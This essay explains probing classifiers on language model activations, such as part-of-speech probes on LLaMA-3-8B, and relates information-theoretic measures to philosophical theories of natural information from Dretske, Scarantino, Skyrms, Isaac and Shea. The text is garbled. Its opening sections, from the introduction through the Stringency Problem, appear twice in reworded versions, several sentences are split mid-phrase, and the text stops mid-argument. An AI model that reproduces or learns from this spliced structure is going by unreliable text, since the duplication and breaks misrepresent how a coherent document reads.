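# Information-theoretic probing, usable information and graded natural information

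## Probes, bits and natural signs

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they hold information about the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true. Researchers often report the result as an amount of information, and some of their measures come directly from the mathematical theory of communication. Philosophers have also studied what it takes for one thing to carry information about another, as smoke does about fire and tree rings do about a tree's age. Several recent philosophical theories treat information as a matter of degree, and their formulas are similar to those used in probing. It is less clear whether the two groups are describing the same thing.

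### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers, which at first depends only on the token itself. A series of layers then revises the list using the surrounding text, so after a few layers the numbers for "love" in "they love cheese" differ from those for "love" in "their love of cheese". The list computed at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. In LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta, each token has an activation of 4,096 numbers, none of which is labelled.

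Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these activations hold information about parts of speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the usual procedure for this case. The researcher starts with a corpus in which every word is already tagged as a noun, verb, determiner and so on. They run the sentences through the model, record the activation for each word at one layer, and pair each activation with its word's tag. They then train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. The language model stays frozen throughout.

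The simplest common probe is linear. For an activation h it computes a probability for each tag t:

q(t | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a matrix with one row of weights per tag, b adds one number to each tag's score, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b until the correct tags in the training pairs get high probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a probe of this form with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. The probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model.

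In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used LLaMA-3-8B and an English corpus tagged with 17 parts of speech. The corpus contained about 252,000 words and punctuation marks from news, blogs, legal texts and other genres. Because the model often splits a word into several tokens, they used the activation of the leftmost token to represent the word, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. A linear probe for this task has 17 × 4,096 weights, or roughly 70,000. A probe reached 92 percent accuracy from the activations at layer 30, close to the output, and 88 percent from the input embeddings, before any layer had run.

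At the input, the numbers for a token carry no information about the sentence around it, so the small gap means that most of the probe's success needs no context. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a classifier that can identify the word can generally get the tag right.

A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats probing performance as a function of the network, its training data, the probe and the probe's own data, and a change in any of these can change the score. Belinkov dates the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word embeddings. Neuroscience has a similar, older method. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, neuroscientists apply linear classifiers to brain scans to work out what information is present at a given moment.

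### Information in bits

Accuracy counts right answers. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty and how much of it an observation removes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied its standard quantities to part-of-speech probes, and their notation will do here. Let T be the tag of a word drawn at random from some body of text, and let R be the activation for that word. The entropy of T is

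H(T) = − Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over all the tags. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 17 tags were equally common, the entropy would be log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. In real text it is lower, because nouns far outnumber interjections and a guesser has something to go on.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the tag that remains, on average, once the activation is known:

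H(T | R) = Σ p(r) H(T | R = r)

The term H(T | R = r) is the entropy of the tag given one particular activation r, and the formula averages it over activations according to how often they occur. Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between tag and activation is zero when the two are independent, and it equals H(T) when the activation determines the tag. It is also symmetric, so the tag carries as many bits about the activation as the activation carries about the tag.

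The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a case far simpler than a language model. Take a detector for some property that is present half the time. The detector fires with probability 0.9 when the property is present and with probability 0.1 when it is absent. Before anyone looks at the detector, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. The detector fires on half of all occasions, and by Bayes' rule the property is present on 90 percent of those. When the detector stays silent, the property is absent with the same probability, 0.9. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

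− 0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A detector that is right nine times in ten thus removes only about half of the uncertainty. The figure belongs to the detector at even odds. With a rarer property the same device would carry a different number of bits.

For the detector we know every probability because we stipulated them. For the activations of a language model nobody knows the true p(t | r). What a researcher has is the probe's own set of probabilities, q(t | r), and the quantity that can be measured with them is the cross-entropy:

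H_q(T | R) = − average of log₂ q(t | r)

The average is over pairs of tags and activations as they actually occur. In practice, researchers estimate it from the probability the probe gave to the correct tag in each test pair. The true cross-entropy is never smaller than the conditional entropy. The difference between them is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones.

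Suppose an observer of the detector is too cautious and gives probability 0.7 to whichever answer the detector favors. The cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, about 0.64 bits. Subtracting that from the original 1 bit would underestimate the detector's information as 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. An overconfident observer who gives probability 0.99 does slightly worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits. Both observers are right 90 percent of the time, as is one who gives 0.9, so accuracy can't distinguish between them.

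All of these quantities measure an amount of information averaged over many occasions. They don't specify what a single activation indicates about the word the model is processing, which is the kind of question the philosophical theories start with.

### Smoke, fire and Dretske's condition

Much of this work starts from a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957), between the natural meaning in sentences like "Those spots mean measles" and what someone means by a remark. If the spots mean measles in this natural sense, the patient has measles, whereas the words "It is raining" keep their meaning even when someone says them and it is not raining.

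Philosophers now use "natural information" for what one state indicates about another through a real connection between them, without convention or intention. Smoke indicates fire whether or not anyone is watching, but an observer must be aware of the correlation between the two to infer fire from smoke (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, 2005). A probe learns the corresponding correlation from its labeled training pairs.

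Fred Dretske gave the idea its best-known definition in the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In symbols, a signal r carries the information that s is F, relative to background knowledge k, when

p(s is F | r, k) = 1 and p(s is F | k) < 1

A signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal makes it certain and it was not certain already. Dretske (1983) gives the example of a gas gauge in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The gauge carries the information that there is gas left in the tank only if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1.

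The information a signal carries depends on the receiver's background knowledge k. Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, retells Dretske's example of a guessing game with a nut under one of four shells. Two shells have turned out empty when a newcomer joins, and then a third turns out empty. The empty third shell carries the information that the nut is under the fourth for the original players, but not for the newcomer, who missed the earlier turns.

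Dretske also required the connection to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in, but not about a room across town that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if that other room cooled down.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty, a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each at 0.91, but not the information that s is both, since the joint probability can be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost in copying. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, but small losses at each link can take the whole chain below any threshold short of 1. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones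 does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to suppose that they have the information that it is.

Hardly any real signal meets Dretske's requirement of certainty. A Geiger counter had served as a textbook illustration of his definition, with the click making it certain that a particle was emitted. In the same journal discussion, Patrick Suppes replied in *Probability and information* (1983) that counters in real experiments always produce some false alarms and some misses, and that it would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information. Suppes was also not much persuaded by the arguments for requiring certainty. He considered it an ordinary fact about probability that a conjunction can be less probable than its parts, and he thought some loss of information along a chain of copies was to be expected. Tree rings also fail to meet the definition. Stegmann notes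 that a cold spell can add an extra ring, yet a whole science dates trees by counting rings.

Dretske replied that any measurement takes some conditions as fixed, such as the spring in the meter or the wires of the doorbell, and proposed to set the probability of their failing at zero. This helps with exotic failures but does little for ordinary ones. Scarantino, who calls the difficulty the Stringency Problem in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), gives the example of children who ring the bell and run away. They are common enough that a ring does not guarantee a visitor, even when the wiring works perfectly. This seems to me true of most signals, though the point does not depend on intuitions about doorbells.

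## Probes, bits and natural signs

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations hold information about some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true. Researchers often report the result as an amount of information, and some of their measures come directly from the mathematical theory of communication. Philosophers have separately studied what it takes for one thing to carry information about another, as smoke does about fire and tree rings do about a tree's age. Several recent philosophical theories treat this information as a matter of degree, which makes their formulas similar to those in the probing literature, but it is less clear whether the two groups are describing the same thing.

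### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list initially depends only on the token, but a series of layers then revises it using the surrounding text. After a few layers, the numbers for "love" in "they love cheese" differ from those in "their love of cheese". The list a network computes for an input at a given layer is called an activation. In LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta, each token has an activation of 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

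Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these activations hold information about parts of speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the usual procedure for this case. The researcher starts with a corpus in which every word is already tagged as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, runs the sentences through the model, and records the activation for each word at one layer. This produces a list of pairs, each an activation with its tag. The researcher trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The language model stays frozen throughout.

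The simplest common probe is linear. For an activation h it computes a probability for each tag t:

q(t | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a matrix with one row of weights per tag, b adds a number to each tag's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b until the correct tags in the training pairs get high probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a probe of this form with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. The probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model.

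A newer study shows some of the choices behind such a number. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) probed LLaMA-3-8B for part of speech, using 17 tags and an English corpus of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks from news, blogs, legal texts and other genres. The model often splits a word into several tokens, so they had to choose which token's activation would represent the word. They chose the leftmost, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. A linear probe for this task has 17 × 4,096 weights, or roughly 70,000. A probe reached 92 percent accuracy from the activations at layer 30, close to the output, and 88 percent from the input embeddings, before any layer had run.

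The small gap means that most of the probe's success needs no context, because a token's vector at the input contains no information about the surrounding sentence. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a classifier that can identify the word can generally get the tag right.

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats the score as a function of the network, the data that trained it, the probe and the probe's own data, so a change in any of these can change the score. Belinkov dates what may be the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word embeddings. An older, related method is used in neuroscience, where, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans.

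### Information in bits

Accuracy counts right answers. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty and how much of it an observation removes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied its standard quantities to part-of-speech probes, and their notation is convenient. Let T be the tag of a word drawn at random from some body of text, and let R be the activation for that word. The entropy of T is

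H(T) = − Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over all the tags. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 17 tags were equally common, the entropy would be log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. In real text it is lower, because nouns far outnumber interjections and a guesser has something to go on.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains for someone who knows the activation:

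H(T | R) = Σ p(r) H(T | R = r)

The term H(T | R = r) is the entropy of the tag given one particular activation r, and the formula averages it over activations according to how often they occur. Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between tag and activation is zero when the two are statistically independent, and it equals H(T) when the activation determines the tag. It is also symmetric, so the tag and the activation carry the same number of bits about each other.

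The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a case far simpler than a language model. Take a detector for some property that is present half the time. The detector fires with probability 0.9 when the property is present and with probability 0.1 when it is absent. Before anyone looks at the detector, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. The detector fires on half of all occasions, and by Bayes' rule the property is present on 90 percent of those. When the detector stays silent, the property is absent with the same probability, 0.9. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

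− 0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A detector that is right nine times in ten thus removes only about half of the uncertainty. The figure belongs to the detector at even odds. With a rarer property the same device would carry fewer bits.

The detector's probabilities are a stipulation. For the activations of a language model nobody knows the true p(t | r). What a researcher has is the probe's own set of probabilities, q(t | r), and these yield a cross-entropy:

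H_q(T | R) = − average of log₂ q(t | r)

The cross-entropy is an average over pairs of tags and activations as they actually occur. A researcher estimates it on the test pairs from the probability the probe gave to each correct tag. The true cross-entropy is never smaller than the conditional entropy. The difference between them is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones.

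Suppose an observer of the detector is too cautious and gives probability 0.7 to whichever answer the detector favors. The cross-entropy is − 0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, about 0.64 bits. Subtracting that from the original 1 bit would give the detector's information as 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. An overconfident observer who gives 0.99 has a slightly higher cross-entropy, about 0.68 bits. These two observers and one who gives 0.9 are all right 90 percent of the time, so their accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

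All of these quantities are averages over many occasions. They measure an amount of information but don't specify what any single activation indicates about the word the model is processing. The philosophical theories start with individual cases.

### Smoke, fire and Dretske's condition

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished sentences like "Those spots mean measles" from talk of what someone meant by a remark. The words "It is raining" keep their meaning when it is not raining, but it is contradictory to say that the spots meant measles and that the patient did not have measles.

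Philosophers now use the term natural information for what one state indicates about another through a real connection between them, without convention or intention. Smoke indicates fire whether or not anyone is watching. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) points out that an observer must be aware of the correlation to infer fire from smoke. A probe learns the corresponding correlation from its labeled training pairs.

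Fred Dretske gave the idea an influential definition in the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In symbols, a signal r carries the information that s is F, relative to background knowledge k, when

p(s is F | r, k) = 1 and p(s is F | k) < 1

On Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is true only if it makes certain what was not certain already. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of a gas gauge, which carries the information that there is gas left in the tank only if the reading makes the probability of this 1.

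The information a signal carries depends on the receiver's background knowledge k. Stegmann's *Evolution and information* retells Dretske's example of a guessing game with a nut under one of four shells. A newcomer joins after two shells have turned out empty, and then a third turns out empty. For the original players, the empty third shell carries the information that the nut is under the fourth, but it doesn't for the newcomer, who missed the earlier turns.

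Dretske also required the connection to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in, but not about the temperature of a room across town that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if that other room cooled.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both, since the joint probability can be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost in copying. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, but small losses at each link can take the whole chain below any threshold short of 1. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94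 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to suppose that such a person has the information that it is.

Hardly any real signal meets Dretske's definition, because it requires certainty. A review of Dretske's book had illustrated the definition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that an alpha ray was there. Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), replied that counters in real experiments always produce some false alarms and some misses, and that it would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information. Suppes was also unimpressed by the arguments for requiring certainty. It is ordinary for a conjunction to be less probable than its parts, and anyone should expect some information to be lost along a chain of copies. Tree rings also fail the definition. Stegmann notes that a cold spell can add an extra ring,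 yet a whole science dates trees by counting rings.

Any measurement takes some conditions as fixed, such as the spring in a meter or the wires of a doorbell, and Dretske defended his account by proposing to set the probability of their failing at zero. This deals with exotic failures but does little for ordinary ones. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), Scarantino calls the difficulty the Stringency Problem and points to children who ring the bell and run away. Because of them, a ring does not guarantee a visitor, even when the wiring works perfectly.

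The 0.9 detector fails Dretske's test in the same way. Its firing raises the probability of the property from 0.5 to 0.9, so on Dretske's definition it does not carry the information that the property is present, even though the mutual information between the detector's output and the property is 0.53 bits. A probe that mistags 8 percent of words also fails the test if its output counts as the signal. The underlying activation might still pass, because it could determine the tag completely even if a linear probe fails to extract it. Scarantino and others respond to the Stringency Problem by dropping the demand for certainty, so that natural information comes in degrees.

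### What "encodes" can mean

Probing researchers rarely mention natural information. They usually say that activations "encode" something, and Belinkov found that they used the related terms loosely. They took a good probe score to show the quality of the activations, or the readability or extractability of information in them, often without defining these terms. "Encodes" can mean at least three different things.

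A property is decodable if some specified probe can predict it better with the activations than without them. Decodability therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina. Its signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can extract that information only after further processing. A more powerful decoder could extract it directly. Some measures of information include such limits on the observer in their definition.

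A claim about natural information concerns the state and the world, and needs no decoder. On Dretske's view the information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it, so a state can carry information that a given probe misses. A probe can also exploit an accidental pattern in its data to predict something the state carries no information about. Dretske imagines that, by coincidence, one person's phone rings whenever a stranger elsewhere dials a certain number. Someone who knew of the pattern could use the ringing to predict the dialing, yet the ringing would carry no information about it.

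Saying that a state represents something is a stronger claim than saying it carries information, because a representation can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though its internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's and so carry just as much information about it. The states count as wrong only relative to some standard of what they are for. Dretske similarly distinguished the two notions because beliefs can be false, while information, on his 1981 definition, cannot. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), natural information requires no cognitive system, whereas representation requires a system that uses a state in ways sensitive to what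 the state is about.

Researchers disagree about how much more a representation needs. Under the criteria for language models that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023, the system must use the information in an activation to perform its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the use requirement but drops the misrepresentation requirement.

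In practice, writers move quickly from claiming that a property can be decoded from a model's activations to claiming that the model represents it. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that a linear classifier on layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B separated true from false statements with 94 percent accuracy, and concludes that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. The score supports the claim that truth can be decoded for statements like those in the test, but showing that the model determines or represents truth would take other evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more guarded. They write that if a probe can tell almost without fail from a system's activations whether a cat is present, the activations "likely represent the cat", and at the very least carry mutual information with the presence of cats. They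 then discuss experiments that alter activations to check whether the system's output depends on them.

Even careful surveys shift between senses of "encoded". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a probe can properly support the conclusion "*P* is encoded", meaning that the information is present, but not "the model uses *P*". Elsewhere in the same discussion, they warn that a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from the activations, not that it is encoded there in any meaningful sense. Machine learning researchers habitually call every activation a "representation", which makes such shifts easy to miss.

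The 92 percent result from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B therefore leaves two questions open. The first is which theory of information, if any, the measurements built on such probes implement. It could be Dretske's, one of its graded successors, or something that makes sense only relative to an observer. The second is how much a successful probe shows. It may show only that a classifier can recover the tag, or also that the activation carries natural information about parts of speech, or even that some state of the network is about nouns and verbs and could be wrong about them.

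## Theories on which natural information comes in degrees

A theory on which natural information comes in degrees must replace the certainty that Dretske required. It could use the probability of the state given the signal, or how much the signal changed that probability. These measures can differ greatly, since a positive test can make a rare disease many times more probable and still leave it improbable. Scarantino built a theory around this distinction, and Stegmann, in an overview of the field, rates the theory the most sophisticated of the probabilistic accounts.

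### Incremental information and overall support

Rudolf Carnap noticed in 1950 that people who say that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence, or only that the evidence has made it more probable than before. Scarantino treats signals as evidence and states of affairs as hypotheses, and keeps the two meanings apart. Write r for a signal, s for a state of affairs and d for the background data, which are the propositions relative to which the signal changes a probability. The signal carries incremental information about the state when

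p(s | r, d) ≠ p(s | d)

and the overall support that the signal gives the state is simply p(s | r, d).

Incremental information is positive if the signal raises the probability of a state and negative if it lowers it, so a rising barometer carries negative information about rain. Dretske's definition describes an extreme case in which a signal carries positive incremental information and gives an overall support of 1.

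On this theory, what a signal indicates about a state is defined only relative to specified background data. These data are propositions that nobody has to know or believe. A biologist explaining why a monkey reacts to an alarm call needs the data available to that monkey, but the definition also allows purely hypothetical data.

A 1967 example by I. J. Good shows how much background data can matter. Suppose someone knows that they live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. They meet a bird at random, and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the black crow lowers the probability that all crows are black from 50 percent to about 9 percent. With more ordinary background data,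 a black crow would raise that probability.

Scarantino gives up Dretske's idea that information exists independently of any interpreter, but holds that it is still objective, just as a car's speed is objective even though it is relative to an observer. The signal and the background data together determine the probability, regardless of what anyone thinks. This assumes that if two people with the same evidence disagree about a probability, at least one of them is wrong. Subjective Bayesians reject that assumption. If they are right, a signal could carry different information for two recipients with the same data.

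### Bits for a single signal

Dretske had also tried to measure how much information a signal carries about a state. Entropy and mutual information would not do, because he was interested in individual signals. He started from the surprisal of the state, −log₂ p(s), which is high when the state is improbable, and subtracted the uncertainty that remains after the signal:

−log₂ p(s) − E(r), where E(r) = −Σ p(s′ | r) log₂ p(s′ | r)

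The sum runs over every state s′ that the source could be in. Scarantino points out that E(r) is therefore still an average, and has the same value for every state. For example, a source might have four equally likely states, A to D, and a signal might change their probabilities to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Each state had a surprisal of 2 bits before the signal, and the remaining uncertainty is about 1.04 bits. By Dretske's formula, the signal carries 0.96 bits of information about each state, even though it made B more than three times as probable and the others much less probable.

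Scarantino replaces the formula with one from a 1961 book by Robert Fano, the singular mutual information of a state and a signal:

i(s; r) = log₂ [ p(s | r) / p(s) ]

All the probabilities are relative to the background data. The value is positive when the signal raises the probability of the state, negative when it lowers it, and zero when it makes no difference. In the four-state example, the value is 1.68 bits for B, −1.84 for A and C, and −2.06 for D.

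Shannon's mutual information is the average of these values. To see this, weight each value by the probability p(s, r) that the state and the signal occur together, and split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference:

Σ p(s, r) log₂ [ p(s | r) / p(s) ] = −Σ p(s, r) log₂ p(s) + Σ p(s, r) log₂ p(s | r)

Summing p(s, r) over all signals gives p(s), so the term with log₂ p(s) is the entropy H(S). Since p(s, r) equals p(r) p(s | r), the term with log₂ p(s | r) is −H(S | R), the negative of the conditional entropy. The total is H(S) − H(S | R), which is the mutual information.

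An average can hide a good deal. Suppose that the detector described earlier, with the same error rates, now looks for a property that is present in only 1 percent of cases. It fires on 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108 of all occasions, and

p(present | fires) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

Firing makes the property about eight times as probable, which is roughly 3 bits of positive incremental information, but the property is still absent in eleven of every twelve firings. The full set of values follows.

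| Detector | Property | Share of occasions | Probability before | Probability after | Singular mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | present | 0.9% | 1% | 8.3% | +3.06 bits |
| fires | absent | 9.9% | 99% | 91.7% | −0.11 bits |
| silent | present | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | −3.16 bits |
| silent | absent | 89.1% | 99% | 99.9% | +0.01 bits |

The weighted average, or mutual information, is about 0.025 bits, compared with 0.53 bits when the property was present half the time. At even odds, though, a firing carried only 0.85 bits about the presence of the property, because a probability of one half can at most double. So when the property is rarer, a firing carries more incremental information but gives far less overall support, and the mutual information is about twenty times smaller. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same device look highly informative or nearly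 useless.

The ranking also depends on measuring change by a ratio. Bayesians have proposed several measures of confirmation, including one that subtracts the old probability from the new. On that measure, the firing at even odds ranks higher, with a rise of 40 percentage points against 7. Scarantino provisionally adopts the logarithm of the ratio because it is one of the viable Bayesian measures and fits Shannon's theory.

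Scarantino includes both the change in a state's probability and its final probability in a signal's informational content, because both are worth knowing. The content lists each possible state of the source, along with the incremental information the signal carries about it (the change) and the overall support the signal gives it (the final probability). In practice the entries can be rough. For instance, an eagle alarm call might greatly raise the probability that an eagle is present and leave it very high, while counting strongly against other predators.

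### Information without truth

When the detector for the rare property gives a false alarm, the firing carries the same 3 bits about the property's presence as a correct firing does, because the definition depends only on probabilities. This conflicts with Grice's view that spots cannot mean measles in a patient who does not have measles. *Information without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini 2010) had already defended the claim that a signal can carry information about a property's presence when the property is absent.

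Scarantino and Piccinini's argument depends on the difference between information *that* something is so and information *about* its being so. When children ring a doorbell and run away, the ring does not carry the information that a visitor is at the door, since there isn't one. It does carry information about a visitor's being there, namely that there probably is one, which is why people open the door. Dretske had accepted part of the distinction. They quote him as writing in 1981 that information about something comes in degrees, while the information that it is F is all or nothing. They think he neglected the graded kind because he wanted a theory of knowledge. Explaining behavior requires graded information, because animals survive by acting on imperfect correlations and sometimes flee from things that only sound like predators.

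Scarantino and Piccinini state their condition a little differently from the 2015 theory. They require that the state be more probable given the signal than given the signal's absence:

p(s | r) > p(s | not r)

When a signal is neither certain nor impossible, a property is more probable with the signal than without it exactly when the signal raises the property's probability above its starting point. The two comparisons differ in size, though. When the detector fires, the rare property is 8 times as probable as it was at the start and 74 times as probable as it is when the detector stays silent.

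The distinction between "that" and "about" allows imperfect signals to carry information, and keeps that information from being false, by making the probability part of what the signal conveys. A false alarm is then not a mistake, since it conveys only that the property has become more probable, which is true. So the theory cannot by itself explain how a state could be wrong about the world. Scarantino does not expect it to, and regards natural information as something for a separate theory of representation to build on.

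### Content as a list of changes

Brian Skyrms reached a similar account by studying how simple agents could evolve a system of signals. In a 2010 book, Skyrms identified the content of a signal with the way it moves probabilities, and wrote it as a vector with one entry for each state of the world:

⟨ log₂ [p(s₁ | r) / p(s₁)], log₂ [p(s₂ | r) / p(s₂)], … ⟩

For the four-state signal the vector is ⟨−1.84, 1.68, −1.84, −2.06⟩. Skyrms gets a single amount of information for the signal by averaging the entries, weighting each by the probability of its state after the signal. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, here 0.96 bits. It matches the figure from Dretske's formula because the four states started out equally likely. In this example Dretske's formula correctly gives the amount of information in the signal as a whole, and the error was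 to read that figure as the amount about each state.

Scarantino's main complaint about Skyrms is that a recipient wants to know what the world is probably like, and changes in probability alone don't determine that. An entry of 3 bits fits a rise from 1 to 8 percent and also one from 10 to 80 percent. Other critics worry about error. Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of *Photinus* fireflies and eat the males that respond. On Skyrms's account, the signal raises the probability of both a mate and a predator, and both changes match the actual frequencies, so Skyrms can say only that it conveys a kind of half-truth. Birch (2014) argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that the account doesn't properly allow for misrepresentation, and proposes that a signal's content depends on the information it *would* carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a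 stable arrangement in which different states of the world produce different signals. A deceptive flash could then be false, but its content would depend on how the population of senders and receivers evolves as well as on the actual probabilities.

Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, find a tension between Skyrms's measure and his talk of information flowing through networks. The measure is based on how probabilities change, and these changes do not always show the causal route by which one part of a network affects another.

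Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that Shannon's theory already contains a notion of content. Shannon himself called the meaning of messages irrelevant to the engineering problem, and most philosophers have concluded that his theory measures only amounts of information. But the theory presupposes a stable joint probability distribution over a set of events, from which one can calculate, for each event, the log ratio for every other event. On Isaac's account, the resulting vector is what the event means, in Grice's natural sense of meaning. He traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, which used log probabilities to weigh how strongly intercepted symbols counted for or against a hypothesis about the Enigma machine.

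Smoke's vector has large positive entries for fire, danger and low visibility, and perhaps a negative one for thunderstorms. Events with nearly parallel vectors, such as dark clouds and low air pressure, are near-synonyms. The content also depends on the environment, so smoke would not mean fire in a world where fire was constant and smoke only occasional.

One difficulty for any such theory is that correlation is symmetric and reference is not, since "dog" refers to dogs but dogs do not refer to the word. Isaac replies that an event means a change in probabilities, but the change does not mean the event. This is correct, but smoke and fire are still signs of each other, as Isaac accepts. Someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door has reason to expect smoke behind it. The division of events into signs and things signified comes from the organisms that notice some events and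 care about others.

Isaac also offers empirical support. The log ratio is known in computational linguistics as pointwise mutual information, and in 2007 Bullinaria and Levy used it to build vectors for words from the words that appear near them in a large corpus. They compared many kinds of vector on tasks such as picking synonyms in an English test. The best performers were vectors of this type with every negative entry replaced by zero. The unmodified vectors, which Isaac identifies with content, performed worst. Isaac attributes this to small samples, in which chance gaps produce large negative values. The modified vectors had an even bigger lead on a smaller corpus, which fits this explanation. But the modified vectors discard every case in which one word makes another less likely. Isaac also acknowledges that the vectors capture what words indicate about other words, not what they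 mean about the world.

### Accidental correlations and useful ones

Isaac requires only that the probabilities be stable, and Scarantino requires even less. Suppose that every coin in Nelson Goodman's pocket happens to be silver. For someone who knows this, the fact that a particular coin is in the pocket carries the information that it is silver, although only chance connects the pocket with the metal. The connection could fail with the next coin Goodman put in his pocket, but Scarantino treats reliability as separate from whether a signal carries information. He adds that a theory of representation may well have to require reliability.

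Nicholas Shea's account of 2007 excludes accidents from the start. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, compares it with its rivals and quotes the definition, on which R carries the correlational information that a condition C obtains if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R)

This condition applies to types of event, and individual signals appear to inherit the information from their type. Stegmann distinguishes raising a chance from merely coinciding. If C occurs 70 percent of the time whether or not R does, R coincides with C more often than not but carries no information about it. Scarantino objects to the words "that C obtains", which sound odd when a signal raises the chance of C from 1 to 2 percent. Stegmann also reports the philosopher Kraemer's objection that if false alarms inherit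 the information that C obtains, some natural information is false.

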